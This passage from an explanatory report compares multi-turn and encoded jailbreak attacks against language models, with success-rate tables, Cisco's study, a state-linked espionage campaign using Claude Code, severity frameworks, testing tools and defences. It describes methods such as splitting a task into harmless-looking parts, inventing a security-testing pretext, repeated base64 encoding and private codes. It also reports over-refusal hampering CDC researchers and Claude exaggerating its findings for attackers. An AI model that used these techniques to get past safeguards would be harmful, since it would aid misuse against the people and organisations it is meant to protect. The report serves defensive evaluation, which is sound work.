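| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 62.6% to 63.1% for both lists | – | 59.2% | 70.6% |
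| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

On Llama 3 70B, the bulleted list reached 63.1% and the numbered list 62.6%. The paper's headline gain of 17.5 points, from 71.5% to 89.0% on GPT-4o, compares one conversation with the best of three messages. Individually, the flattened formats raised the ASR in six of the 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other six, with an average gain of about two points. Even so, the attacks mostly still worked without the separate turns.

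However, when only answers with the maximum harm score of 1 count as successes, flattening lowered the success rate in ten of the 12 comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. The grading was also uneven, since the judge read only the last reply in a conversation but the whole combined reply to a flattened message.

Ha and colleagues found a similar pattern with the guard model Llama Guard 3. It missed 66.1% of the original conversations and between 56.6% and 58.5% of the flattened messages, depending on the format. Flattening increased the miss rate only if the attacker could try all three formats, which raised it to 71.0%.

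All 537 conversations had already succeeded against at least one model before Ha and colleagues flattened them into single messages. The red-teamers had used the replies to find out which questions a model would answer, which words made it refuse and when to change the subject, and the flattened messages keep what they learned. The study therefore shows that targets are often vulnerable without separate turns, but not that an attacker could have written the same messages without a conversation.

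The original conversations may also have been at a disadvantage, because replayed messages don't adapt to a new model's replies. A few tactics, such as asking the model to continue from its own refusal, tended to work less well in a single message than in a conversation.

### Retries, feedback, wording and history

None of these studies varies retries, feedback, wording and history separately on the same targets, so the share of a multi-turn ASR due to each is unknown. These shares also depend on the attack and the target.

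Retries matter most when the target's replies vary and the attacker can start over. *MT-JailBench* compared repeated runs of Crescendo's single general strategy with X-Teaming's separate plans, under the same retry and restart rules. After enough runs, the two reached similar success rates, so random variation in the messages did about as well as planned variety. In Jain and colleagues' control experiment, by contrast, retries without feedback never worked.

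That experiment is also the best evidence that feedback helps, because both groups had the same number of attempts. *MT-JailBench* supports this too. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which base each message on the target's last reply, came first and second on all four targets under both controls. They also differ from the other attacks in other ways, so feedback may not fully explain their ranking.

Wording can make a very large difference even when the number of turns stays the same. In He and colleagues' study, a small three-billion-parameter attacking model averaged 29.0% before attack training and 85.0% after, with a limit of five turns in both cases. They trained it with the same targets and judge they used for the main results, which may have inflated the gain, but the trained model also beat the other attacks under two other judges. This fits Zhang, Wei and colleagues' finding that the way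 an attack generates its messages explains most of the differences between attacks.

The effect of conversation history is the hardest to isolate. Russinovich and colleagues changed only the earlier turns in an experiment with a mild swear word and found a huge effect, but on one old model. Gibbs and colleagues kept the user's words the same and found an average difference of only three points between requests sent in one turn and those split across several, but they ran each prompt only once.

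When He and colleagues removed one earlier exchange from each successful conversation and resent the same last message, the new reply was no longer harmful in 47.1% of cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a model can also answer differently when the whole conversation is intact. About a third of Jain and colleagues' replays failed against the original target, which suggests that chance could account for a good part of the effect.

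History can also help the target. When Jain and colleagues let the target remember earlier rounds but left the attacker's instructions unchanged, the ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, with 54 contests in each condition. Nearly all of the drop came from the meeting-transcript scenario, where successes fell from 13 to one, while the paper-review scenario had five successes in both conditions. When the attacker's instructions also accounted for the target's memory, the overall ASR was lower still, at 14.8%. These attackers repeatedly attempted an obvious goal, so a target with memory could see the earlier failures. Crescendo deletes refused messages from the history and keeps the cooperative replies, which may be why a longer conversation helps it.

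## The size of the gap in current models and in real misuse

Few of the controlled comparisons so far included recent commercial models. Conley and Chang tested 15 of them for Cisco and published the results in May 2026. All 15 are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, which testers can reach only through an API. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in total. The study also covers 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

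### Fifteen closed models

The table shows nine of the models in order of single-turn attack success rate (ASR). For the two Nova Lite models, the single-turn rate is the multi-turn rate plus the difference that Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
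| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Nova 2 Lite and the non-reasoning version of Grok are a tenth of a percentage point apart on single-message attacks, but they have the lowest and highest rates of all 15 models on multi-turn attacks. The six models not shown, four from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4, have multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

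Relative increases in attack success rate can mislead, because a model that starts near zero can show a large increase and still resist most attacks. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's only fourfold, but Gemini 3 Pro's final rate was three times as high as GPT-5.4's.

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the two versions differ in one setting and went through the same evaluation, but it covers only one model. Conley and Chang want developers to publish how such settings affect safety, since a customer may not know which version a product uses.

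The smaller differences between models mean little. Each model faced an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks. If those attacks were independent, the margin of error for GPT-5.4's rate would be about four percentage points. But they came from only about 97 conversations per model, and if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as nine points. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would still be far above its single-turn rate, but there would be no good reason to rank Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%) ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%).

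Conley and Chang also divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Role-play had the highest average ASR, at 29.89%, and Crescendo had the lowest, at 20.04%. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so the choice of model mattered much more than the strategy.

Cisco's earlier results were more uniform. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, and more than 90% of the time on Mistral Large-2, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. The three Nova models do not fit that pattern.

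### What else differs between the two tests

Cisco's single-turn prompts cover hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, among other content. The multi-turn attacks use separate categories, including murder, forest exploitation, branded content and getting the model to reveal its system prompt. Conley and Chang don't show that the single-turn and multi-turn sets had the same goals, so this isn't a meaning-matched comparison, in which only the form of a request changes.

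The Nova results also suggest that the single-turn and multi-turn tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker with several turns can open with the best single message, so extra turns shouldn't lower the attack success rate by 26 to 35 points if the goals were the same and one success was enough to count a conversation as broken.

Conley and Chang's 11.16% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is a share of attacks, not of conversations, and each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. If the model received an average share of the attacks, about 52 of 466 succeeded. Those successes could have fallen in roughly 11% of its conversations if they were tightly clustered, or in 54% if each fell in a different one. The 11.16% therefore doesn't show how often a persistent user gets a harmful reply. The attack budgets were also unequal, which can create a gap by itself.

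The verdicts are another weak point, because Conley and Chang took them from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them and treat labelling accuracy as outside the scope of their study. *MT-JailBench* showed how heavily a multi-turn ASR can depend on the judge, so a judge that more readily counted conversations as successful attacks could account for part of Cisco's gap. Cisco's researchers also chose prompts partly because they were likely to succeed, so, as Conley and Chang acknowledge, the rates don't estimate how common successful attacks are in the real world.

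The study tested models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product usually has. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The reduction could be large. If a guardrail caught nine in ten of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.4, the ASR would fall from 24.68% to about 2.5%. Digital Trends, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Cisco's researchers also got past the safeguards of three finished products, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within five turns, but it gives no success rate.

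Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers decide that models' built-in safeguards aren't enough. SC Media quotes the company's conclusion that the "security perimeter has to move outside the model", to guardrails, monitoring and similar measures. Because of Cisco's commercial interest, an independent replication would be valuable, especially one that rechecked the verdicts.

None of this easily explains why the ranking changed so much. For more than half of the models, Cisco's single-turn scores predicted its multi-turn scores poorly, regardless of how much of the difference was due to the additional turns.

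### Cisco's three proposals

Conley and Chang propose three practices for organisations that release or deploy models:

1. Publish the ASR for each of the five multi-turn strategies with every release.
2. Hold a deployment for review if the ASR rises by more than three points on any of the three most successful single-turn techniques or the three weakest content types.
3. Review a model by hand if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

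The first would give readers more information than one average, provided that developers also published their budgets and judges. The second would probably raise many false alarms. Conley and Chang chose three points because it is larger than the widest margin of error in their single-turn results, ±2.11 points, but that margin is for all 2,006 prompts. For a technique with 100 prompts and an ASR of 25%, the margin is about ±8.5 points, so a three-point rise could easily be chance.

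The third practice would have flagged eight of the 15 models, including all three Nova models, whose multi-turn rates were lower. It would miss a model that went from 1% to 15%. It would also pass a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests, so it can only supplement a limit on the rates themselves.

### What developers publish about their own models

Some developers already report multi-turn results in system cards, which describe how a company tested a model before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in Cisco's study, has separate sections for single-turn and multi-turn tests.

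The cards are less useful for comparing companies. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to reflect new adversarial behaviour and found overall performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6's. Cisco had measured a 13.36% multi-turn ASR for Sonnet 4.6, so comparable performance doesn't necessarily mean that attacks rarely work. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8. It also found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests in both kinds of test, which is direct evidence that the score of a model tested without that prompt can understate the safety of the product.

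OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates a fixed list of jailbreak prompts from attackers that adapt over several turns. Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do poorly on them. In a headline comparison from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that set also contains prompts designed to break Sol or its predecessors, part of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

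For the adaptive test, OpenAI reports results by the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, as Cisco did.

The same card also covers prompt injections planted in outside content that an agent reads. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol.

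These tests all produce percentages, but they count different things.

| Test | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|
| Conley and Chang's multi-turn attacks | Attacks that succeed |
| OpenAI's adaptive jailbreaks | Cases where the model withstands all *n* attempts |
| OpenAI's simulated mental health conversations | Messages from the model that comply with policy |
| Gray Swan's prompt injections | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |

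Suppose every attack on the bakery's assistant has an independent 1% chance of success. The three methods would give different results for this same assistant. Cisco's would give an ASR of 1%, Gray Swan's would give an ASR of 14%, and OpenAI's would give a 37% chance of withstanding 100 attempts.

### How much effort a working attack takes

A rate also doesn't show how hard it was to find an attack. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on many different harmful requests. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

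FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured the effort in dollars (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each of four models. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity.

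| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be due to sampling chance. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol don't show that these models never gave a harmful answer, because an attack that worked on 70% of requests would not count as universal. The lower limit on cost is also uncertain. A search can fail through bad luck, so if the failed search cost $14,200, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way could be as low as about $4,700. The attacks all came from published techniques, so someone who invented a new one might pay much less.

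More recent results show similarly wide differences between models. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks and is funded separately from the company's work for AI developers. On its prompt injection test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against an open Nvidia model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure in at least some current models.

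### What attackers have done

The clearest public case of real attackers using these methods is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

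The operators divided the campaign into technical tasks that looked routine on their own, and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. This combined payload splitting with false context. Claude could have refused every time a single-turn suite asked it to break into a company's network, and the results would not have shown whether it was vulnerable to this approach.

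Even so, getting past the refusals did not guarantee success. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the targets also seem to have kept the attackers out. The account is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't give the share of requests that Claude refused, so nobody can calculate an ASR from it.

Other companies have described simpler versions of the same methods. Google's threat intelligence group reported in November 2025 that Gemini had refused to help a user linked to China, who then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful information. That pretext fits in a single message, so a single-turn suite could include it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models had refused openly malicious requests from Russian-speaking criminals, who then asked for pieces of code that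 looked harmless separately. OpenAI concluded that the attackers it had caught were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new offensive abilities from it.

There is also some evidence about biology, but it reveals little about technique. According to Digital Trends, again drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and bioweapons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts. The report doesn't establish how many of those users needed a jailbreak, how many meant to hurt anyone, or whether anyone tried to act on the answers.

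These cases show that attackers do split up tasks and invent context, but not how common those methods are, because companies detect only some attacks and choose which of those to publish. An attacker who divides a request among several accounts or companies is harder to catch than one who asks openly, so the published cases probably underrepresent the attacks that single-turn suites are most likely to miss.

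### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

An attack success rate (ASR) weights every success equally. In Cisco's study, extracting a system prompt counts as a successful attack, and these attacks had an average ASR of 41.33%. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent system prompt extraction in Claude, and publishes the system prompts itself. Two models could therefore have the same ASR even if one reveals its system prompt and the other helps write malware.

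In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, released a first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks by severity. It covers only jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. Business Standard lists the framework's four factors, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains how each receives a score from zero to three.

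| Factor | What it measures | A low score at the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the attacker gets beyond what other tools already offer | The recipe is already in a published cookbook |
| Capability scope | How many kinds of task the jailbreak works on | It extracts the lemon cake recipe and nothing else |
| Ease of deployment | How easily someone can put the jailbreak to use | Each recipe takes an expert an hour of careful conversation |
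| Ease of discovery | How easily others can find the technique | It took months of specialist work and remains secret |

Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the final rating. A jailbreak that offers nothing new scores zero for gain, even if anyone can use it. A score of three means the jailbroken model performs about as well in a cyberattack as it would with no safeguards.

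The baseline for capability gain changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's earlier draft scale, which has similar factors, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for gain, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The draft also lowers the score if the model produces so many wrong answers that only an expert could pick out the right ones.

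The framework could help interpret multi-turn results. An attack that needs a skilled person to steer each conversation should score lower for ease of deployment than a message anyone can paste, but the difference disappears once someone automates the conversation, as Crescendo and X-Teaming do. Reporting the severity of each successful technique alongside the ASR would show whether the extra successes from multi-turn attacks are worth worrying about.

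The scale is still untested. The Forum invited comments until December 21, 2026, and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. The scale's ratings also depend on judgment, and developers and outside researchers may judge differently. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside findings but dispute how severe they are. He runs FAR.AI, so he has an interest in companies taking such findings seriously.

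### The missing numbers between success and harm

For one kind of misuse, the expected number of harmful acts that a model adds can be written as

$$H = N \times s \times g \times a$$

where *N* is the number of attempts by people who want to cause harm, *s* is the share that succeed against the finished product, *g* is the share of those successes that provide something the person couldn't easily have obtained elsewhere, and *a* is the share of those that lead to a completed act.

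Suppose rivals make 1,000 attempts (*N*) to get recipes from a bakery's assistant, and 10% succeed (*s*). Half of the 100 recipes are already in cookbooks, and the rivals bake and sell one in ten of the rest, so the assistant has caused five cakes made from stolen recipes to go on sale. If the bakery had relied on a single-turn suite that put *s* at 2%, it would have expected one. That estimate is too low by a factor of five, but if the bakery doesn't know whether rivals will make 100 attempts or 10,000, its uncertainty about *N* matters more, because it changes the estimate by a factor of 100.

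Red-team suites estimate only *s*, usually for a bare model and attacks that the tester chose. There are no public figures for *N* for any major model, and there is little evidence on *g*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that almost a third of replies in the pilot of a Tech Against Terrorism benchmark gave meaningful help to users posing as terrorists. Those users were testers, so the result doesn't show what real terrorists ask for or whether the answers would change what they can do.

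Attackers can also choose which model to use, which complicates *s*. Someone who fails against Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, or download an open model and remove its safety training. How much harm is prevented by making one model safer therefore depends partly on what the alternatives can do. This matters more for ordinary requests than for tasks that only the most capable models can complete.

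Refusing more requests has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives have hesitated to make their models refuse many biology questions, because drug developers and public health workers rely on the answers.

Developers could publish how many of the accounts they ban for attempted misuse had split up a request, invented a context or encoded their text. Testers could then weight each kind of attack more realistically. The counts would still leave out attackers the developers did not detect.

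## Testing and defending whole conversations and decoded text

A tester can widen a single-turn suite without writing new behaviours by testing each existing one in every combination of text form and conversation structure. For the bakery's assistant, one combination might be the lemon cake request encoded in base64 and split across five messages.

### What a full grid costs

Suppose a suite has 200 behaviours. The tester picks eight text forms, such as plain English, base64, word substitution and homoglyphs, and three structures: a single message, the same words split across five messages, and a live attacker with up to ten turns. Models can answer the same prompt differently, so each combination runs five times:

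$$200 \times 8 \times 3 \times 5 = 24{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

Counting only runs underestimates the work involved, because a conversation needs several replies. The three structures need one, five and up to ten replies per run, so the target may write up to 128,000 replies in all. The live attacker writes up to 80,000 messages, and the judge grades at least 24,000 results. Adding a harmless twin for each behaviour, to detect models that refuse everything or can't decode the text, doubles these figures.

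Software testers often shrink such grids with pairwise testing, which covers every pair of settings at least once but not every combination. There are 1,600 pairs of behaviour and text form, and by rotating the structures, a tester can cover all the other pairs within the same 1,600 combinations. With five samples each, that makes 8,000 runs. The reduction grows with the number of settings. With three system prompts and guardrails on or off, the full grid would need 144,000 runs, while a pairwise design could still need only 8,000.

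But pairwise testing leaves out 3,200 of the original 4,800 combinations. Suppose the assistant gives away the lemon cake recipe only when the request is both split and in base64. The suite might test lemon cake in base64 as one message, lemon cake split in plain English, and a bun recipe in base64 and split, and miss the failure. The design also undermines meaning-matched comparisons, because the base64 requests sent as one message differ in meaning from the split ones. If the effect of form matters most, the tester could run the full grid on 67 behaviours. That takes 8,040 runs, about the same as the pairwise design, and keeps every comparison matched, but it leaves 133 behaviours untested.

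Another shortcut is to run every combination once and then rerun only those that fail. If 10% of the 4,800 combinations fail on the first pass, running each of those four more times brings the total to 6,720 runs. However, a combination that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of looking safe on a single run, compared with 59% over five runs.

The extra runs can also distort the average. Suppose 480 of 4,800 combinations always fail and the rest never do, so the true attack success rate (ASR) is 10%. If the tester reruns each failure four times and pools both passes, the result is 2,400 failures in 6,720 runs, or 36%. The tester should calculate the overall rate from the first pass alone and use the repeats to measure how often each failure recurs.

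*MultiBreak* shows how searching for failures can change what a suite contains. Its developers kept the conversations in which the attack succeeded and trained their attack generators on them. High-risk advice, such as medical or financial guidance, rose from 8% of the original goals to 25% of the finished set, while fraud and market deception fell from 20% to 9%. An average over the finished set therefore gives much more weight to high-risk advice than an average over the original goals would.

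### What garak and PyRIT offer

Testers can get some of these tests from garak, an open-source scanner for language models. Each of its encoding probes encodes a piece of text, which can be an English sentence, web code, shell commands or slurs, and tries to get the target model to produce the original. Detectors then check how much of the original text appears in the reply, and one of them accepts a partial decoding.

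A hit means that the model decoded a banned string and repeated it, which is weaker evidence than an answer to an encoded request. If the bakery's assistant turns `bGVtb24gY2FrZQ==` into "lemon cake", it has revealed nothing sensitive. For a test closer to the grid, garak has "buffs" that convert prompts into base64 or character codes without changing the request itself. Garak's *Ascii Smuggling* documentation page describes probes for invisible text, which use tag characters and variation selectors.

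PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, has a similar set of tests, which Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes as inspired by garak. According to *Source code for pyrit.scenario.scenarios.garak.encoding*, the tests encode slurs and snippets of web attack code by default, ask the target to decode them, and score whether it repeats the content. The available encodings include base64, ROT13, Morse code, leetspeak and invisible characters. A hit has the same limited meaning as in garak.

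PyRIT also runs multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo. The simplest one that Microsoft documents is a loop of attacker, target and judge, with a limit on the number of turns. Testers can attach converters, which rewrite each message in another form, so one set-up can test both multi-turn and encoded attacks. They can also start an attack from a prepared conversation to test requests that depend on earlier turns.

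The toolkit can also simulate a conversation before the tester contacts the real target, using a function that Microsoft provides. One model plays both the attacker and the target, for three turns by default, and the tester can then send the resulting prompts to the real target. The prompts are new each time, but they respond to simulated replies that may be quite different from the real target's.

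Agents are harder to cover. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a hands-on review for the Cloud Security Alliance, lists multi-turn dialogue and scoring among the toolkit's strengths, but reports limits in how it tracks an agent's state and analyses behaviour over long periods. Tests run with it would probably miss an attack that plants a false memory and waits a month.

### Conversations written in advance

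MultiBreak contains 10,389 stored attacks, each with two to six user messages, aimed at 2,665 distinct goals. Three open models wrote the new conversations. The developers sent these to several other models and had automated judges grade the replies. They kept a conversation if it stayed close to its goal and succeeded in at least 75% of model-judge pairs. Another model rewrote the borderline ones.

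Adding MultiBreak to a plain-text suite gives a tester many conversations, but only 34 of the attacks use obfuscation or encoding, so most of the grid is still empty.

The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge. On a small DeepSeek model, it was 83.3% according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to GPT-4o-mini. When people labelled a sample of that model's replies, they agreed with Llama Guard 77.2% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini only 13.4%. But Llama Guard also marked 60% of the harmless replies as harmful, so neither judge gives a reliable rate for this model.

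MultiBreak found that conversations beat single messages by a margin that grew with the number of turns, but this comparison has another weakness besides the different wording. Conversations entered the set only after they had been shown to work. The single messages came from ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text, and the paper describes no similar selection for them. ADV-LLM is also weak against some targets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, measured its ASR at 63.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and 6.7% on GPT-4.1-mini, both of which are among MultiBreak's targets.

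A smaller test in *MultiBreak* avoids most of the selection problem. The researchers had their trained generators write conversations for 50 new goals and did not filter out the conversations that failed.

| Target | Original single request | Two to six turns | Seven to ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

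The conversations still did better, but only by 3 to 13 points, whereas the gap in one category of the main comparison reached 44.8 points at six turns. The longest conversations had no overall advantage over the shorter ones. The sample is small, since 8% of 50 requests is four successes, but the results suggest that selection explains a good part of the larger gap.

### Planned messages that work without replies

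*SEMA*, from a team that overlaps with MultiBreak's, trains a model to write an entire conversation before the target has answered anything. During training, the messages go to a practice target, and a grader scores the last reply:

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\,A\,(K+D)$$

*A* is how well the reply matches the original goal, *K* is how risky it is, and *D* is how detailed it is, each from 0 to 1. If a customer tries to get the lemon cake recipe but gets detailed instructions for an ordinary sponge, *A* is close to zero, so the whole score is too.

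Feng and colleagues call this kind of wandering "intent drift", and it can make a judge that only looks for refusals badly overcount successes. ActorBreaker's success rate on gpt-oss-20b was 88.3% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 6.5% when a model checked whether the reply served the original goal. In one case, a harmful request about identity theft had turned into a question about how a famous fraudster influenced security practices.

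With one attempt at each of 159 HarmBench behaviours, SEMA's planned conversations succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across three models, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo and 37.3% for X-Teaming. An attacker evidently doesn't have to read the target's replies to succeed over several turns. The attacking model did much of its adapting in training, where it learned from thousands of replies by a practice target.

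The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Crescendo, which wrote its messages while talking to GPT-4.1-mini. The other targets received replays of those messages. On GPT-4.1-mini itself, where Crescendo could adapt, SEMA still led 79.8% to 47.8%. On gpt-oss-20b, the two tied at 15.1% under the stricter judge even though Crescendo's messages were replays, so a live version might have won.

Unlike a stored list, SEMA can also generate a new plan for every attempt. Feng and colleagues report that, on GPT-4.1-mini, five attempts per behaviour raised the ASR to 96.8% and 20 raised it to 99.7%.

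### Why stored tests go stale

Stored conversations are useful for comparisons over time. If a bakery runs the same set before and after an update, the attacks are identical, so any change in the score must come from the assistant, the judge or chance. Repeating the set a few times shows how much of the change could be due to chance.

The messages become less useful over time, though. Some of MultiBreak's messages thank the target for its detailed information even when it has just refused. Developers can also train on a published set, so a falling score may mean only that the model has learned to refuse those particular conversations.

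*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that fixed tests can greatly overstate how well a defence works. The team attacked 12 published defences, whose developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Their automated attackers proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to write better prompts. Two defences that reword the instructions around untrusted text let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones.

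They also reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, the technique behind RR. In Li and colleagues' tests, human red-teamers had broken RR far more often than automated attacks had. The new attacker improved its prompts through trial and error against the defence, so part of the humans' lead may have come from adapting to RR rather than from the extra turns.

Filters did little better. The search attack got past three of the four it faced more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a red-teaming competition, more than 500 people collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. Because this result compares a crowd's pooled efforts with one program, it is weak evidence of how a single person would do.

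Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the filter tests, let the search use the filter's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could fail, not what resources an ordinary attacker would need. Most of the defences target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks by the user. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust a low score on a fixed test, but they don't give a good estimate of everyday risk.

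A sensible suite can use both a stored test set, to track changes between releases, and a live attacker with access to any new defence, to check whether a good score holds up when someone is trying to lower it.

### Decoding before checking

One defence is to give the guardrail a decoded copy of each message while the model receives the original. To make the copy, software first cleans up look-alike and invisible characters as far as Unicode normalisation allows, then decodes anything that resembles a known encoding.

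A filter has to decode text repeatedly because an attacker can encode it more than once. Encoding "lemon cake" in base64 twice gives `YkdWdGIyNGdZMkZyWlE9PQ==`, and one round of decoding only recovers `bGVtb24gY2FrZQ==`, which still contains neither word. A limit of three or four rounds keeps a message from tying up the filter, but an attacker can get past the limit by adding one more layer of encoding.

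The decoder also has to avoid treating ordinary text as encoded. The word "cake", for example, is valid base64 because it has four characters, all from the base64 alphabet. It decodes to the letter q followed by two bytes that aren't readable text. A guardrail should therefore check the original text and only those decoded versions that look like language.

A decoder written in advance can't cover a private code, such as a customer's instruction to read "violin" as "lemon". A language model can decode such text, but only if it is given the message that contains the key, as is also true of Broomfield and colleagues' rewriting guardrail. The assistant's replies need to be decoded the same way, since they may also use the code.

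### Anthropic's classifiers for prompts and replies

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a guardrail that Anthropic trained for this kind of problem. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply at any token. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals.

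Sharma and colleagues prepared the classifiers for disguises by translating and paraphrasing the examples, applying jailbreak techniques to them, and generating long prompts and multi-turn attacks. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to agree on a code that would make the reply unreadable without the prompt. This training covers the violin trick at the point where the customer explains the code.

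Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded model, with bounties of up to $15,000, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tried encodings, gradual escalation and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted an attack that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

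But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more computation. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on the prototype, while the evidence for the improved version comes from a prepared set of attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues distrust.

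That set was still well designed. It included 5,681 attempts that used techniques or transformations left out of training. Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training, so a model's failure to read a cipher couldn't count as a successful defence. They also had a model turn encoded replies, such as those in base64, into plain English before grading them.

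The red teaming also exposed a fault outside the classifiers that a test of the output classifier alone would have missed. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because the software let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised a flag.

### Reading the reply together with the request

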